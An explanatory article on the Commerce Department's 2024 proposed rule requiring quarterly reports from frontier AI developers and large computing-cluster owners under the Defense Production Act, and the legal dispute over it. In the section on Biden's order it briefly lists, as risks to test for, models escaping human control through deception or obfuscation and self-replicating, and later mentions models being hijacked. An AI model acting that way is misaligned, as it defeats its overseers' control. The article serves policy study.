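# The Commerce Department's 2024 proposed reporting rule for frontier AI models and its abandonment

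## The executive order, the Defense Production Act and the first survey of AI companies

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, proposed that developers of very large AI models and owners of very large computing clusters report to it every quarter. BIS was acting on an instruction in Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence, which President Joe Biden had signed on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law on industrial mobilization, for its legal authority. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule, which never took effect.

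BIS is best known for export controls, the licensing of foreign sales of goods and technology with military uses. It also surveys the industries the US military depends on, and it drafted the AI rule as an addition to its regulations on those surveys.

A proposed rule has no legal force until the agency publishes a final version. The agency first publishes a draft in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, then takes written public comments for a set period and considers them. BIS published its AI draft on 11 September 2024 and accepted comments until 11 October (Federal Register, 2024). An executive order binds federal agencies once the president signs it, without this procedure. But a president can impose duties on private companies only where a statute gives him the power to do so, which is why the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, became part of a dispute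 about AI.

### What Biden ordered

The central term in Biden's order (Federal Register, 2023) is "dual-use foundation model". Section 3(k) defines this as an AI model that learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in raw material without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The order gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and escaping human control through deception or obfuscation. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards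 to block such uses.

Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing such models or "demonstrating an intent" to develop them. These companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from physical and digital attack. They had to disclose who owned and possessed the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, which is structured testing that tries to make a system fail or reveal dangerous abilities, and what they had done in response.

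The red-teaming was supposed to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until then, Biden required companies to report any testing they had done on whether a model could make biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, be used to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself or spread.

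Section 4.2 required companies to report to the government, but it did not require them to get a licence or let the government hold back a release. The interim list covered only tests that a company had already chosen to run. Critics suspected that more controls would follow. Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Republican, warned in Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) of a move towards a "permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a senior adviser at the Commerce Department, answered that the department did not see its use of the DPA that way and that the government needed to understand what the most advanced models could do.

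Cluster owners had to report less. Any company, individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and total computing power. This requirement applied regardless of how the cluster was used.

The definition of a dual-use foundation model turns on what a model can do, and nobody can measure that before training it. Computing power is much easier to plan and count. In section 4.2(b) Biden therefore left it to Commerce to define the technical conditions that would trigger reporting, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them "as needed on a regular basis". Until Commerce did so, these interim thresholds applied:

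- for models in general, more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training, or a hundred trillion trillion;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
- for clusters, machines in a single data center, linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need 10^6 seconds, about eleven and a half days, to reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training runs achieve only part of a cluster's theoretical maximum speed, so in practice it would take weeks. Read literally, the interim clause covered any model above the model threshold, whether or not it was dangerous. Few developers had reason to worry about that in 2023. Even in September 2024, BIS wrote that 10^26 operations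 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", so Biden had in effect set up a reporting system for the next generation of models.

### The Defense Production Act and section 705

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War, and modelled it on the War Powers Acts of the Second World War. Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, a study for the Congressional Research Service, trace what became of its seven original titles. Four of them, which covered matters such as requisitioning property and fixing wages and prices, lapsed in 1953. Three still operate:

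- Title I lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to perform them ahead of other work.
- Title III lets the president expand the supply of critical goods through loans, loan guarantees, purchases and equipment, as when the Defense Department made a $90 million agreement in 2023 to support lithium mining.
- Title VII holds the definitions and an assortment of other powers, among them the power to demand information.

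Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, which it had done 53 times by 2023. Every use of the act must serve "national defense", but Congress has widened that term over the decades to include energy production, homeland security, critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations, and space. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money from the act going in October 2026 to a pipeline meant to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

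Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" from "any person", not only defense contractors, as far as he finds it necessary or appropriate to administer the act. He may require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power includes gathering information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. The main legal dispute over the rule became whether section 705 allows the government to require regular reports on AI safety tests.

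Under Section 705, the president must issue regulations that limit use of the power to cases where a competent authority has already defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry and no federal agency has adequate data. A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the fine in 1992, from $1,000, and it is negligible for a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations. The possibility of prosecution is a stronger deterrent, as is a federal court's power to order compliance with a subpoena and punish defiance as contempt.

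Under section 705(d), officials may not publish or disclose information that the president deems confidential, or that the person who supplied it asks to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalties as a company that refuses to answer. The protection is important to AI developers because their training plans and security arrangements are valuable to competitors and spies.

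In Executive Order 13603, of March 2012, President Barack Obama delegated the president's section 705 power to the Secretary of Commerce, and the department passed it on to BIS. BIS therefore already had the power to survey companies when Biden signed his AI order. Biden's order added an instruction to use that power on AI developers and a list of subjects to ask about.

BIS uses the power routinely. It surveys an industrial sector, usually at the request of the Defense Department, NASA or another agency, and asks about employment, supply chains, finances, production, research and development, investment, competitive outlook and the effect of export controls. Sometimes it adds a few questions specific to the industry. BIS says it does this to "benchmark industry performance" and to draw attention to shrinking manufacturing capacity. Companies must answer. In its instructions for one survey,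 BIS told companies that their individual answers would not affect their eligibility for government funding, and that it wanted their forecasts only for aggregate statistics.

Recent surveys have mostly covered manufactured goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a section 705 survey on how far critical US industries rely on older-generation chips from Chinese manufacturers. The Secretary of Commerce had requested it in response to a report, required by Congress, on whether the US microelectronics industry could support the national defense. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Department of War were preparing to survey about 500 manufacturers on what was holding back additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing, in the defense sector. BIS used the same legal instrument for a different sort of inquiry when it asked a handful of software developers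 whether their product could help someone build a biological weapon.

### The January 2024 survey

BIS sent out a mandatory survey on Friday, 26 January 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline in Biden's executive order. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) had already named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as the kind of company the order would cover.

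Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said at an event of Stanford University's Hoover Institution that the administration was preparing to use the DPA to make companies disclose their safety testing and any models trained with large amounts of computing power, according to Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's summary dated the day the survey went out. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), a fact sheet released on Monday, 29 January, announced that officials had used the DPA to "compel" developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". It said that companies "now must share" this information and must also report large computing clusters, but it did not mention a survey.

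Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as explaining that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies "need to meet that bar". That goes further than Khan's account from the month before, in which the government only wanted to understand the models. Companies also did not yet have a common bar to meet. NIST had not finished its guidance, and companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but not on a standard for carrying them out.

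Officials disclosed little more for most of 2024. In June, Representative Jay Obernolte challenged Raimondo over the use of a wartime law. Her reply, as quoted by an opponent of the policy in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), explained why AI counts as defense technology even though "it's not tanks and missiles." The quoted exchange does not cover what companies had reported.

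BIS did not give the date of the survey or describe its recipients until the September proposal, which said they were companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) wrote that "it now appears" this was the survey the White House had referred to in January. BIS called it a "mandatory survey" in the Federal Register but a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The two descriptions are compatible, since an agency can make a trial run compulsory, but "pilot" is a more modest word than any in the January fact sheet.

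It is also unclear whether companies that owned large clusters but did not build models received the questionnaire. BIS mentioned only model developers as recipients, but another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, wrote that Commerce had collected initial responses from "major AI developers and compute providers". Several of the largest developers own large clusters, so both descriptions could refer to the same few companies.

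BIS disclosed almost nothing about the answers. It wrote that it had "collected information responsive to" section 4.2(a), so at least some companies replied. It did not name them, say how many there were, reproduce the questions or summarize the replies. Section 705(d) explains much of this, since any company could ask for confidential treatment. The section does not obviously rule out a summary, and BIS does publish assessments based on its ordinary surveys. But so few companies could train models of this size that even a total might have identified one of them. As a result, nobody outside the government can tell whether the companies answered fully, or whether officials learned anything that the developers had not already made public.

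One round of answers could not satisfy Biden's order, which asked for information "on an ongoing basis". A survey records only what a company knows and plans on the day it replies. As far as BIS's description of the survey shows, a developer that answered in February and found a dangerous capability in June had no standing duty to report it. The survey also reached only the companies that BIS had already identified. A new entrant planning its first very large training run, the kind of developer the government would be least likely to know about, did not have to report anything until BIS asked.

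BIS could have dealt with this by sending out new questionnaires every few months, since section 705 allows demands "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", but it chose a regulation. A rule requires companies to come forward once they cross a published threshold, and BIS argued that fixed dates would help them plan and reduce their work. It also argued that AI was changing defense industries fast enough to call for an "ongoing assessment". The policy statement that opens U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) lends this some support, since under it agencies that buy for national defense should "continuously assess" what domestic industry can produce. Under the proposal, companies that had completed the January survey would report only what had been added or changed since.

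## What the September 2024 proposal would have required

BIS proposed adding the reporting duties to its industrial survey regulations as a new section, 702.7. A company would first notify BIS by email of an activity above one of two computing thresholds. BIS would then send the company detailed questions about its models, tests and security, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

### Who would have had to notify BIS

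The reporting duty would have applied to every "covered U.S. person", which BIS defined in the Federal Register to include US citizens and permanent residents, any individual located in the United States, and any entity organized under US law, including its foreign branches. Entities included universities and research centers as well as businesses. A company organized in China that trained its models there would not have been covered. An American company could not have avoided reporting by training a model at a foreign branch, although BIS did not mention subsidiaries organized under foreign law.

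A covered person had to notify BIS if it did either of these things, which BIS called "applicable activities", or planned to do so within six months:

- conducting "any AI model training run" that used more than 10^26 computational operations;
- "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a computing cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

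BIS took both computing-power figures from Biden's interim thresholds. It raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped Biden's condition that the machines be in a single data center.

The proposal also specified how to count operations. A multiply-accumulate step, D = A × B + C, would have counted as two. Cluster owners would have had to exclude the effect of sparsity, a hardware shortcut that skips zeros and raises a chip's advertised speed. BIS did not specify the numerical precision, which can change the result by a factor of two because many AI chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

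Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster could complete 10^26 operations, enough to make a training run reportable, in 11.6 days at its theoretical peak, or in 29 days at 40% of peak, a more realistic rate.

Both triggers were loosely drafted. In the preamble, the explanation that precedes the text of a regulation, BIS described a rule for companies developing dual-use foundation models. But the trigger covered "any AI model", as Biden's interim threshold had. A company that trained a very large weather model would therefore also have had to notify BIS, though it could presumably have answered BIS's questions by saying it had no dual-use foundation model.

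Biden's order covered anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster, and BIS repeated this in the preamble, but the proposed rule's reporting trigger covered only "coming into possession" of one. A company that had finished building its cluster before the rule took effect, and planned no other, could have argued that it had nothing to report. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, pointed out a related ambiguity in its comment on the proposal (CCIA 2024). It could not tell what an owner had to do about a cluster it had already reported and was still running, and asked BIS to accept a simple confirmation.

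BIS also left out Biden's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models and said it would deal with these models in a separate survey. Under section 702.7 alone, a developer could have used a thousand times as much computing power on a biological model as under Biden's threshold before having to notify BIS.

### The quarterly timetable

Notifications would have been due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each listing the applicable activities planned for the following six months. Since the dates were three months apart, a company that planned well ahead would normally have reported the same training run twice before starting it.

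Suppose the rule had taken effect, and on 15 April 2025 a developer notified BIS of a training run planned before 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions. If they arrived on 1 May, the developer would have had until 31 May to answer them all. Each time BIS notified the developer that its answers were incomplete, the developer would have had 14 days from the notice to resubmit them. If BIS only wanted an answer clarified, the developer would have had seven days. Section 702.7 expressly let a company ask for more time only when providing clarifications.

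Now suppose the developer cancelled the run in June and planned no other. It would have had nothing to report on 15 July, but it would still have had to email BIS to affirm this, both then and on each of the next six quarterly dates. The last of these seven affirmations would have fallen on 15 January 2027, 21 months after the original notification. A new applicable activity would have restarted the count. If the developer had kept to its plan and started the run in August, it would have had to notify BIS again on 15 July 2025, and its last affirmation would have fallen on 15 April 2027 at the earliest.

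This timetable would have worked poorly for runs planned at short notice. A developer with a cluster at the threshold could have decided on 16 April to start a run of just over 10^26 operations and finished it in mid-May. Its next notification would have been due on 15 July. If BIS had sent questions that day, the answers would have been due on 14 August, three months after the run ended. The developer might not have had to report the run at all. BIS wrote in the preamble that companies would report activities that "occurred during that quarter" as well as planned ones, but the instructions in section 702.7 cover only activities planned for the six months after the notification.

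Two safety groups wanted to close this gap. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, proposed that a company that unexpectedly decided on a reportable run be required to notify BIS promptly, for example within one business week. Otherwise, it warned, companies might have an incentive to start risky runs just after filing a report. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, asked for the same one-week limit when a company discovered unexpected dangerous capabilities in a model. Both proposals would have added little work in quarters when nothing unplanned happened.

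### What BIS would have asked

BIS did not publish the questionnaire. Section 702.7 lists four topics that the questions "must address, but may not be limited to". Three, on training, model weights and red-teaming, repeat Biden's list almost word for word. The fourth covers other information about the models' safety and reliability or about risks to national security, which is so broad that BIS could have asked about nearly anything to do with a model's safety. CCIA wanted BIS to draw up a standard questionnaire through an open consultation and to consult companies again before changing it.

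BIS gave defense-related reasons for requesting each kind of information. It wanted to know who was building the models so it could judge whether defense manufacturers would have access to them. It wanted test results because an unreliable model in military equipment could injure or kill people, and cybersecurity details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It also wanted to know about dangerous capabilities so it could prepare for adversaries who might use them.

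None of the four topics covered computing clusters, although Biden's order required owners to report on them. The list was not exhaustive, so BIS could still have asked about clusters, but MIRI recommended adding them explicitly as a fifth topic. It suggested questions about the number and type of chips, electricity use, large customers and how the owner would shut the cluster down in an emergency.

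Developers often report the average result of a red-teaming test, which can hide a rare but catastrophic one, so Chaudhry asked BIS to collect the raw data, including outliers. Chaudhry also wanted BIS to collect anonymized profiles of the testers, showing their expertise and any financial ties to the developer, and to give employees a confidential way to report findings that the company's report left out. These requests are reasonable because BIS proposed no tests of its own and would have depended on the developer's choice of tests and testers.

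### Workload, frequency and data security

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would together spend 5,000 hours a year answering its survey. CCIA divided this among 15 companies to get 333 hours each and objected that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work, but it offered no estimate of its own. One person could work 333 hours in about eight weeks. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time employees, a small burden for a business that can afford a cluster of 100,000 chips.

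BIS defended the quarterly schedule as a way to get timely information while giving companies regular dates to plan around. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the largest American business lobby, considered quarterly reports unjustified. The Chamber wanted annual reports. CCIA would have accepted annual or semi-annual ones, with 60 days to answer questions instead of 30.

Annual reports would have left a gap, because each notification looked only six months ahead and BIS would have had no advance notice of anything companies planned for the other half of the year. Semi-annual reports would have covered the whole year, but without the overlap between quarterly reports that would have let BIS see whether plans had changed. MIRI supported the quarterly schedule but objected most firmly to intervals longer than six months, so semi-annual reports with prompt notice of unplanned runs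 might have satisfied both MIRI and CCIA.

BIS acknowledged that the information it would collect was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. CCIA objected to the plan to have companies send their notifications by ordinary email. It also wanted BIS to publish its security procedures, collect as little data as possible, and state that the reports were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone can request federal records. Section 705(d) already restricted disclosure by officials, but it did not protect the data from foreign hackers.

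MIRI agreed that a leak could be very damaging, but did not accept this as a reason to report less. It proposed tiers of confidentiality, with the strictest protection for algorithmic secrets and the location of model weights, and a middle tier for test results that BIS could share with other agencies. Chaudhry's request for raw test data conflicts with CCIA's request for minimal collection. The raw output of a biological weapons test might contain dangerous instructions, so BIS would have needed much better security than an email inbox to accept such data safely.

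Some AI developers also commented under their own names. Hugging Face (2024), which hosts and develops openly available models, filed its comment in the same docket, BIS-2024-0047.

### Whether 10^26 operations was the right threshold

BIS took its threshold of 10^26 operations from Biden's order. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a policy group, Omaar objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that a computing threshold might miss high-performing models while burdening open-source projects. MIRI also called training compute an imperfect measure, because developers can improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, giving it better tools or using more computing power when it answers questions. But MIRI knew of no better measure and wanted BIS to keep using training compute until someone found one.

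The best defense of such a threshold is that it serves only as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute to pick out models that may be risky for regulators to examine more closely, and BIS's two stages fit this description. Such a filter can still work if it catches some harmless models, because the company can explain that they are harmless, but it fails if it misses many dangerous ones, because BIS would never send the questions that might reveal the danger.

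By the end of 2026 there was strong evidence that the filter would have missed important models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and had access to the actual figures, which outsiders had usually overestimated. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification that the total includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to solve problems and behave as an assistant. BIS also counted fine-tuning as training, so the comparison with the rule is fair.

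The rule might have missed even more than these figures indicate. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", but did not say whether a developer should add up the compute from all stages of training or treat each stage as a separate run. CCIA complained that the definition was unclear. A developer that counted each stage separately could have stayed under the threshold even if its total compute exceeded it.

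However, Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably exceeded 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic would have had to notify BIS of those runs, and BIS could then have asked about the company's other models. The threshold would have missed a developer completely only if the developer never exceeded it.

Biden had told Commerce to update the thresholds, and BIS wrote that it expected to do so. It seems to have meant raising them, since it suggested that updates might limit how many additional companies had to report. Forecasts gave some reason for this concern. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the European Union's lower threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group, concluded from its own projections that regulators would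 have to handle many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time.

MIRI expected that BIS might have to lower the threshold. It cited an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that required 10^26 operations when BIS published its proposal would have required only about 10^25 by December 2026, 27 months later. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations in its *Advanced AI Framework*, for a law that it wanted Congress to pass. To spare small developers, the law would cover only those that also had more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A similar test, which BIS could have adopted, would largely resolve the concern about too many reports.

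BIS would have had to act quickly, though. It wrote the thresholds into section 702.7, so changing them would ordinarily have required another round of proposal and comment, and it set no date for reviewing them. The reports might not have alerted it to the problem, because a developer whose runs all stayed below 10^26 would have sent none.

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, American bills on frontier AI often took their high thresholds from Biden's order, while the European Union can also designate smaller models individually. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations but requires a state agency to report every year from 2027 on whether to update its thresholds. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that models below that level may still pose risks, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose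 models US government testers had found much easier to hijack than comparable American ones. A lower threshold would not have brought DeepSeek under the proposed BIS rule, because the company was not a covered U.S. person.

The cluster trigger might have filled some of these gaps. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or roughly eightfold in all. A developer that built a cluster on this scale would have had to notify BIS even if it never carried out a run of 10^26 operations. BIS could then have asked about "any" dual-use foundation models the developer had, and the definition of that term in section 702.7 sets no minimum computing power. The developer might have objected that BIS wrote in the preamble that it meant to cover only models that met its technical conditions.

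The trigger would have worked less well for a developer that rented its computing power. The cloud company would have possessed the cluster and notified BIS, but none of the four topics required it to name its customers. MIRI and Chaudhry wanted BIS to collect that information.

A developer could also have used a smaller cluster. Nesov guessed that Anthropic had trained some of its Opus models, a tier below Mythos and Fable, on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100 chips. At 16-bit precision, that many chips have a theoretical peak of about 2.5 × 10^19 operations per second, a quarter of the cluster threshold. At 40% of peak, they would take 116 days to reach 10^26 operations. A developer could thus have trained a model on such a cluster for almost four months without having to report the model or the chips to BIS.

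## The dispute over using the Defense Production Act

BIS could demand quarterly reports only if section 705(a) of the Defense Production Act allowed it. That provision lets the president obtain information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration of" the act. The words "in his discretion" leave most of the judgment to him, but he has to exercise it for the act's purposes. In 2003, Congress added a clause that also lets him gather information for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense.

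BIS could therefore justify a question by showing either that the answer would help the government use another power in the act, such as paying for new factories under Title III, or that the answer belonged in an industry study.

Both depend on what counts as national defense. Congress defined the term to cover production and construction programs for the military and for energy, aid to other countries' armed forces or critical infrastructure, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "any directly related activity". The definition also includes emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, which includes computer systems whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy or public health. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a note to the law firm's clients on Biden's order, traced "emergency preparedness" to a disaster relief law,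 where it includes measures to minimize a hazard's effects on civilians. The firm did not say whether the AI disclosures fell within these terms, but it expected the question to attract attention in the coming months.

### The government's case

Biden's order cited the Defense Production Act without naming a section and gave little legal reasoning. BIS first explained the proposal's connection to the Act in detail in the preamble, published in the Federal Register in September 2024.

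BIS started with the companies that supply the military. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI to make their equipment more accurate and maneuverable. Makers of satellites and radar used it to separate signals from noise, and cybersecurity companies used it to respond faster to attacks. BIS expected dual-use foundation models to improve all these products further. Other countries were working to build such models into their defenses, so American suppliers would have to do the same to stay competitive. BIS pointed out that, under the act, the international competitiveness of US industry directly affects its ability to support the national defense.

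BIS therefore argued that the government had to be ready to make sure defense suppliers could get these models and rely on them. To do that, BIS said, the government needed to know who was building the models, how reliable and secure they were, and what an adversary could do with them. This information would help officials decide whether to "stimulate development" of models, which ones suppliers could safely use, and whether to invest in countering dangerous capabilities. At least the funding decisions are a routine use of the act.

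The weakest step in this argument in 2024 was the prediction that suppliers would need the largest models. BIS wrote that suppliers "will need to integrate" foundation models, which would "likely drive significant advances" in defense industries, but its examples were other kinds of AI already in use, such as software that had piloted a Kratos drone. The prediction has held up well since then. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that by February 2026 the Defense Secretary was threatening to use the act to get Anthropic's technology on the Pentagon's terms.

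BIS also quoted only the first sentence of the law's definition of national defense. It left out the second, which covers emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure and would have helped its case. A test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid is clearly much more relevant to protecting critical infrastructure than to the needs of aircraft manufacturers.

### Production and supply

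Most critics argued that the act exists to get things made. In February 2024, the attorneys general of 20 states, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, made this case in a letter to Commerce Secretary Raimondo. According to a press release from Reyes's office, they said the act lets the president order the production of materials for military defense, but not supervise the development of a new technology.

Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, cited their letter when she chaired a hearing on 21 March 2024 (transcript in House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, *White House Overreach on AI*, 2024). Mace said that Biden's use of the act appeared to be "quite frankly, illegal" and asked what it had to do with defense production. Another Republican, Tim Burchett, asked what goods the order directed companies to produce. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that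 promotes emerging technologies, replied, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

Chilson (2024) argued in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, the written testimony for the hearing, that the act addresses threats to industry's ability to supply what the country needs for defense and disaster recovery. Chilson said there was no shortfall because the United States led the world in AI, and that new duties for the largest models would, if anything, discourage production. Mehra (2025) agreed in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, that AI was "not in short supply", noting that the market had brought in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order.

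The industry-study clause resolves most of these objections. A study does not require a shortage, because it can be used to find out whether one exists or is likely. Section 705 would be nearly useless if the government could ask questions only after establishing that supplies were running out. A survey also does not order anyone to make anything.

Burchett also asked whether the government had ever used the act to extract information from companies rather than to encourage production. Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said they knew of no earlier case. But Chilson had written in the testimony that the government most commonly used section 705 for "industrial base assessments". The two statements are consistent only if he saw those surveys as a way to encourage production. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, a working paper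 from the Institute for Law & AI (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), cites a precedent in the same field, BIS's 1994 assessment of the US artificial intelligence sector.

Bullock and colleagues called it "legally dubious" to argue that the act is about production and not restriction. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also read the act broadly. It described the act as a way to mobilize industry for national security challenges in general, including technological ones, and said its application to AI "can be substantial".

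A narrower version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Chilson observed that industrial base assessments usually help officials decide where to spend Title III money to expand production. Biden's order mentioned no plan for such spending, and BIS raised it in September only as a possibility.

### The absence of an emergency

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had worked with the Democratic majority leader on AI legislation, said in Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) that "there's not a national emergency" on AI and that the act was not made for regulating it. Mace argued that the country was not at war and that any AI emergency would not be temporary, so the president's new powers had no logical end. Chilson added that AI had been developing for decades, with researchers working on neural networks by the 1970s and Google publishing the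 design behind ChatGPT in 2017.

Section 705(a) does not require an emergency. Mehra, although a critic of the order, quoted a passage elsewhere in the act about having critical technology available "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency". BIS's other surveys do not depend on an emergency either, including its planned survey of manufacturers about 3D printing.

Bullock and colleagues considered this objection legally dubious too, but they found better historical support for the concern behind it. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush warned that using section 705 in peacetime to collect data on industry would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. His remark is not binding, and it seems to assume the wording allowed such surveys. Eleven years later, Congress added the sentence on industry studies without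 limiting it to wartime, so the act allows them in peacetime.

The order's defenders at the hearing did not use these arguments. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said Congress had passed only 31 laws in its current term, about half of them naming post offices, and that its inaction created a "vacuum" that the president had to fill. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, also said Biden invoked the act because Congress had not legislated. Congress's inaction may explain why he acted, but it does not give him legal authority. William Timmons, a Republican, replied that slowness in Congress "does not give the President the right to legislate for us". Connolly and Turner Lee would have done better to cite the industry-study clause, which Congress had already passed.

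### Industrial study or AI regulation

In passages of their letter quoted by Fox News, the attorneys general called the reporting requirements "merely a pretext" for identifying AI developers, supervising them and pressing them to change their models "to the administration's liking". They feared, for example, that officials would make developers censor answers in the name of fighting disinformation. They had little information because Commerce had not published its questions. Even in March, Chilson could tell the hearing only that he had heard of a request to some companies in mid-December, about six weeks before the date BIS later gave for its survey.

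Biden's order required companies to report test results but did not make them wait for approval. Some critics described it as stricter than that. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the hearing that developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming" and seek permission to innovate. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Letter for the Record on the Defense Production Act* (2024) likewise described "restrictive" regulations. In October the foundation asked BIS to withdraw the proposed rule, which it said could stifle innovation and threaten companies' confidential information.

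But the administration's statements gave critics some reason to think the reports were mainly about safety oversight. Bullock and colleagues quote Raimondo as saying in January 2024 that companies would have to share their safety data "so we can review it". Buchanan, the White House adviser, had spoken of models meeting a "bar" before release. Neither remark mentioned defense suppliers. BIS published its industrial rationale more than seven months later, and a hostile judge might have suspected that officials had chosen the policy first and looked for a defense purpose afterwards.

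Information can serve more than one purpose, however. BIS's questions about how many companies were building large models, and who had the hardware to do so, were ordinary industrial research. Its questions about security and reliability also fit that description, since a manufacturer should not put a model in a missile launcher if an enemy can manipulate it.

The tests for dangerous capabilities fit less well, because whether a model can help a terrorist make a biological weapon reveals little about the capacity of American industry. BIS argued that the results would show where to invest in defenses, which is plausible but indirect. It could have made a stronger case by relying on homeland security and emergency preparedness, which Congress included in the act's definition of national defense. But it would still have had to explain how the results would help it administer the act, or why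 they belonged in a study of industry.

Mehra similarly criticized Biden's order as a whole, arguing that it included aims that have little to do with national defense, such as labeling AI-generated content and reducing discrimination, fraud and job losses. But she took these aims from the order's opening sections, which covered dozens of policies across the government, so they are weak evidence about the reporting duties in section 4.2. BIS did not rely on these aims in the preamble to its proposed rule.

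### Open-ended reporting

Like BIS's earlier surveys, the January 2024 survey asked for answers once. The proposed rule would have required quarterly reports for as long as a company met the criteria. Bullock and colleagues considered even the order's phrase "ongoing basis" unusual, because past surveys had covered an industry at a particular time.

The wording of section 705(a) partly supports BIS's position. It allows the president to obtain information "by regulation" and to require companies to make reports and keep records. A regulation normally stays in force until the agency changes it, so Congress must have expected some duties to continue. The act's call for defense agencies to assess industry continuously also supports this reading.

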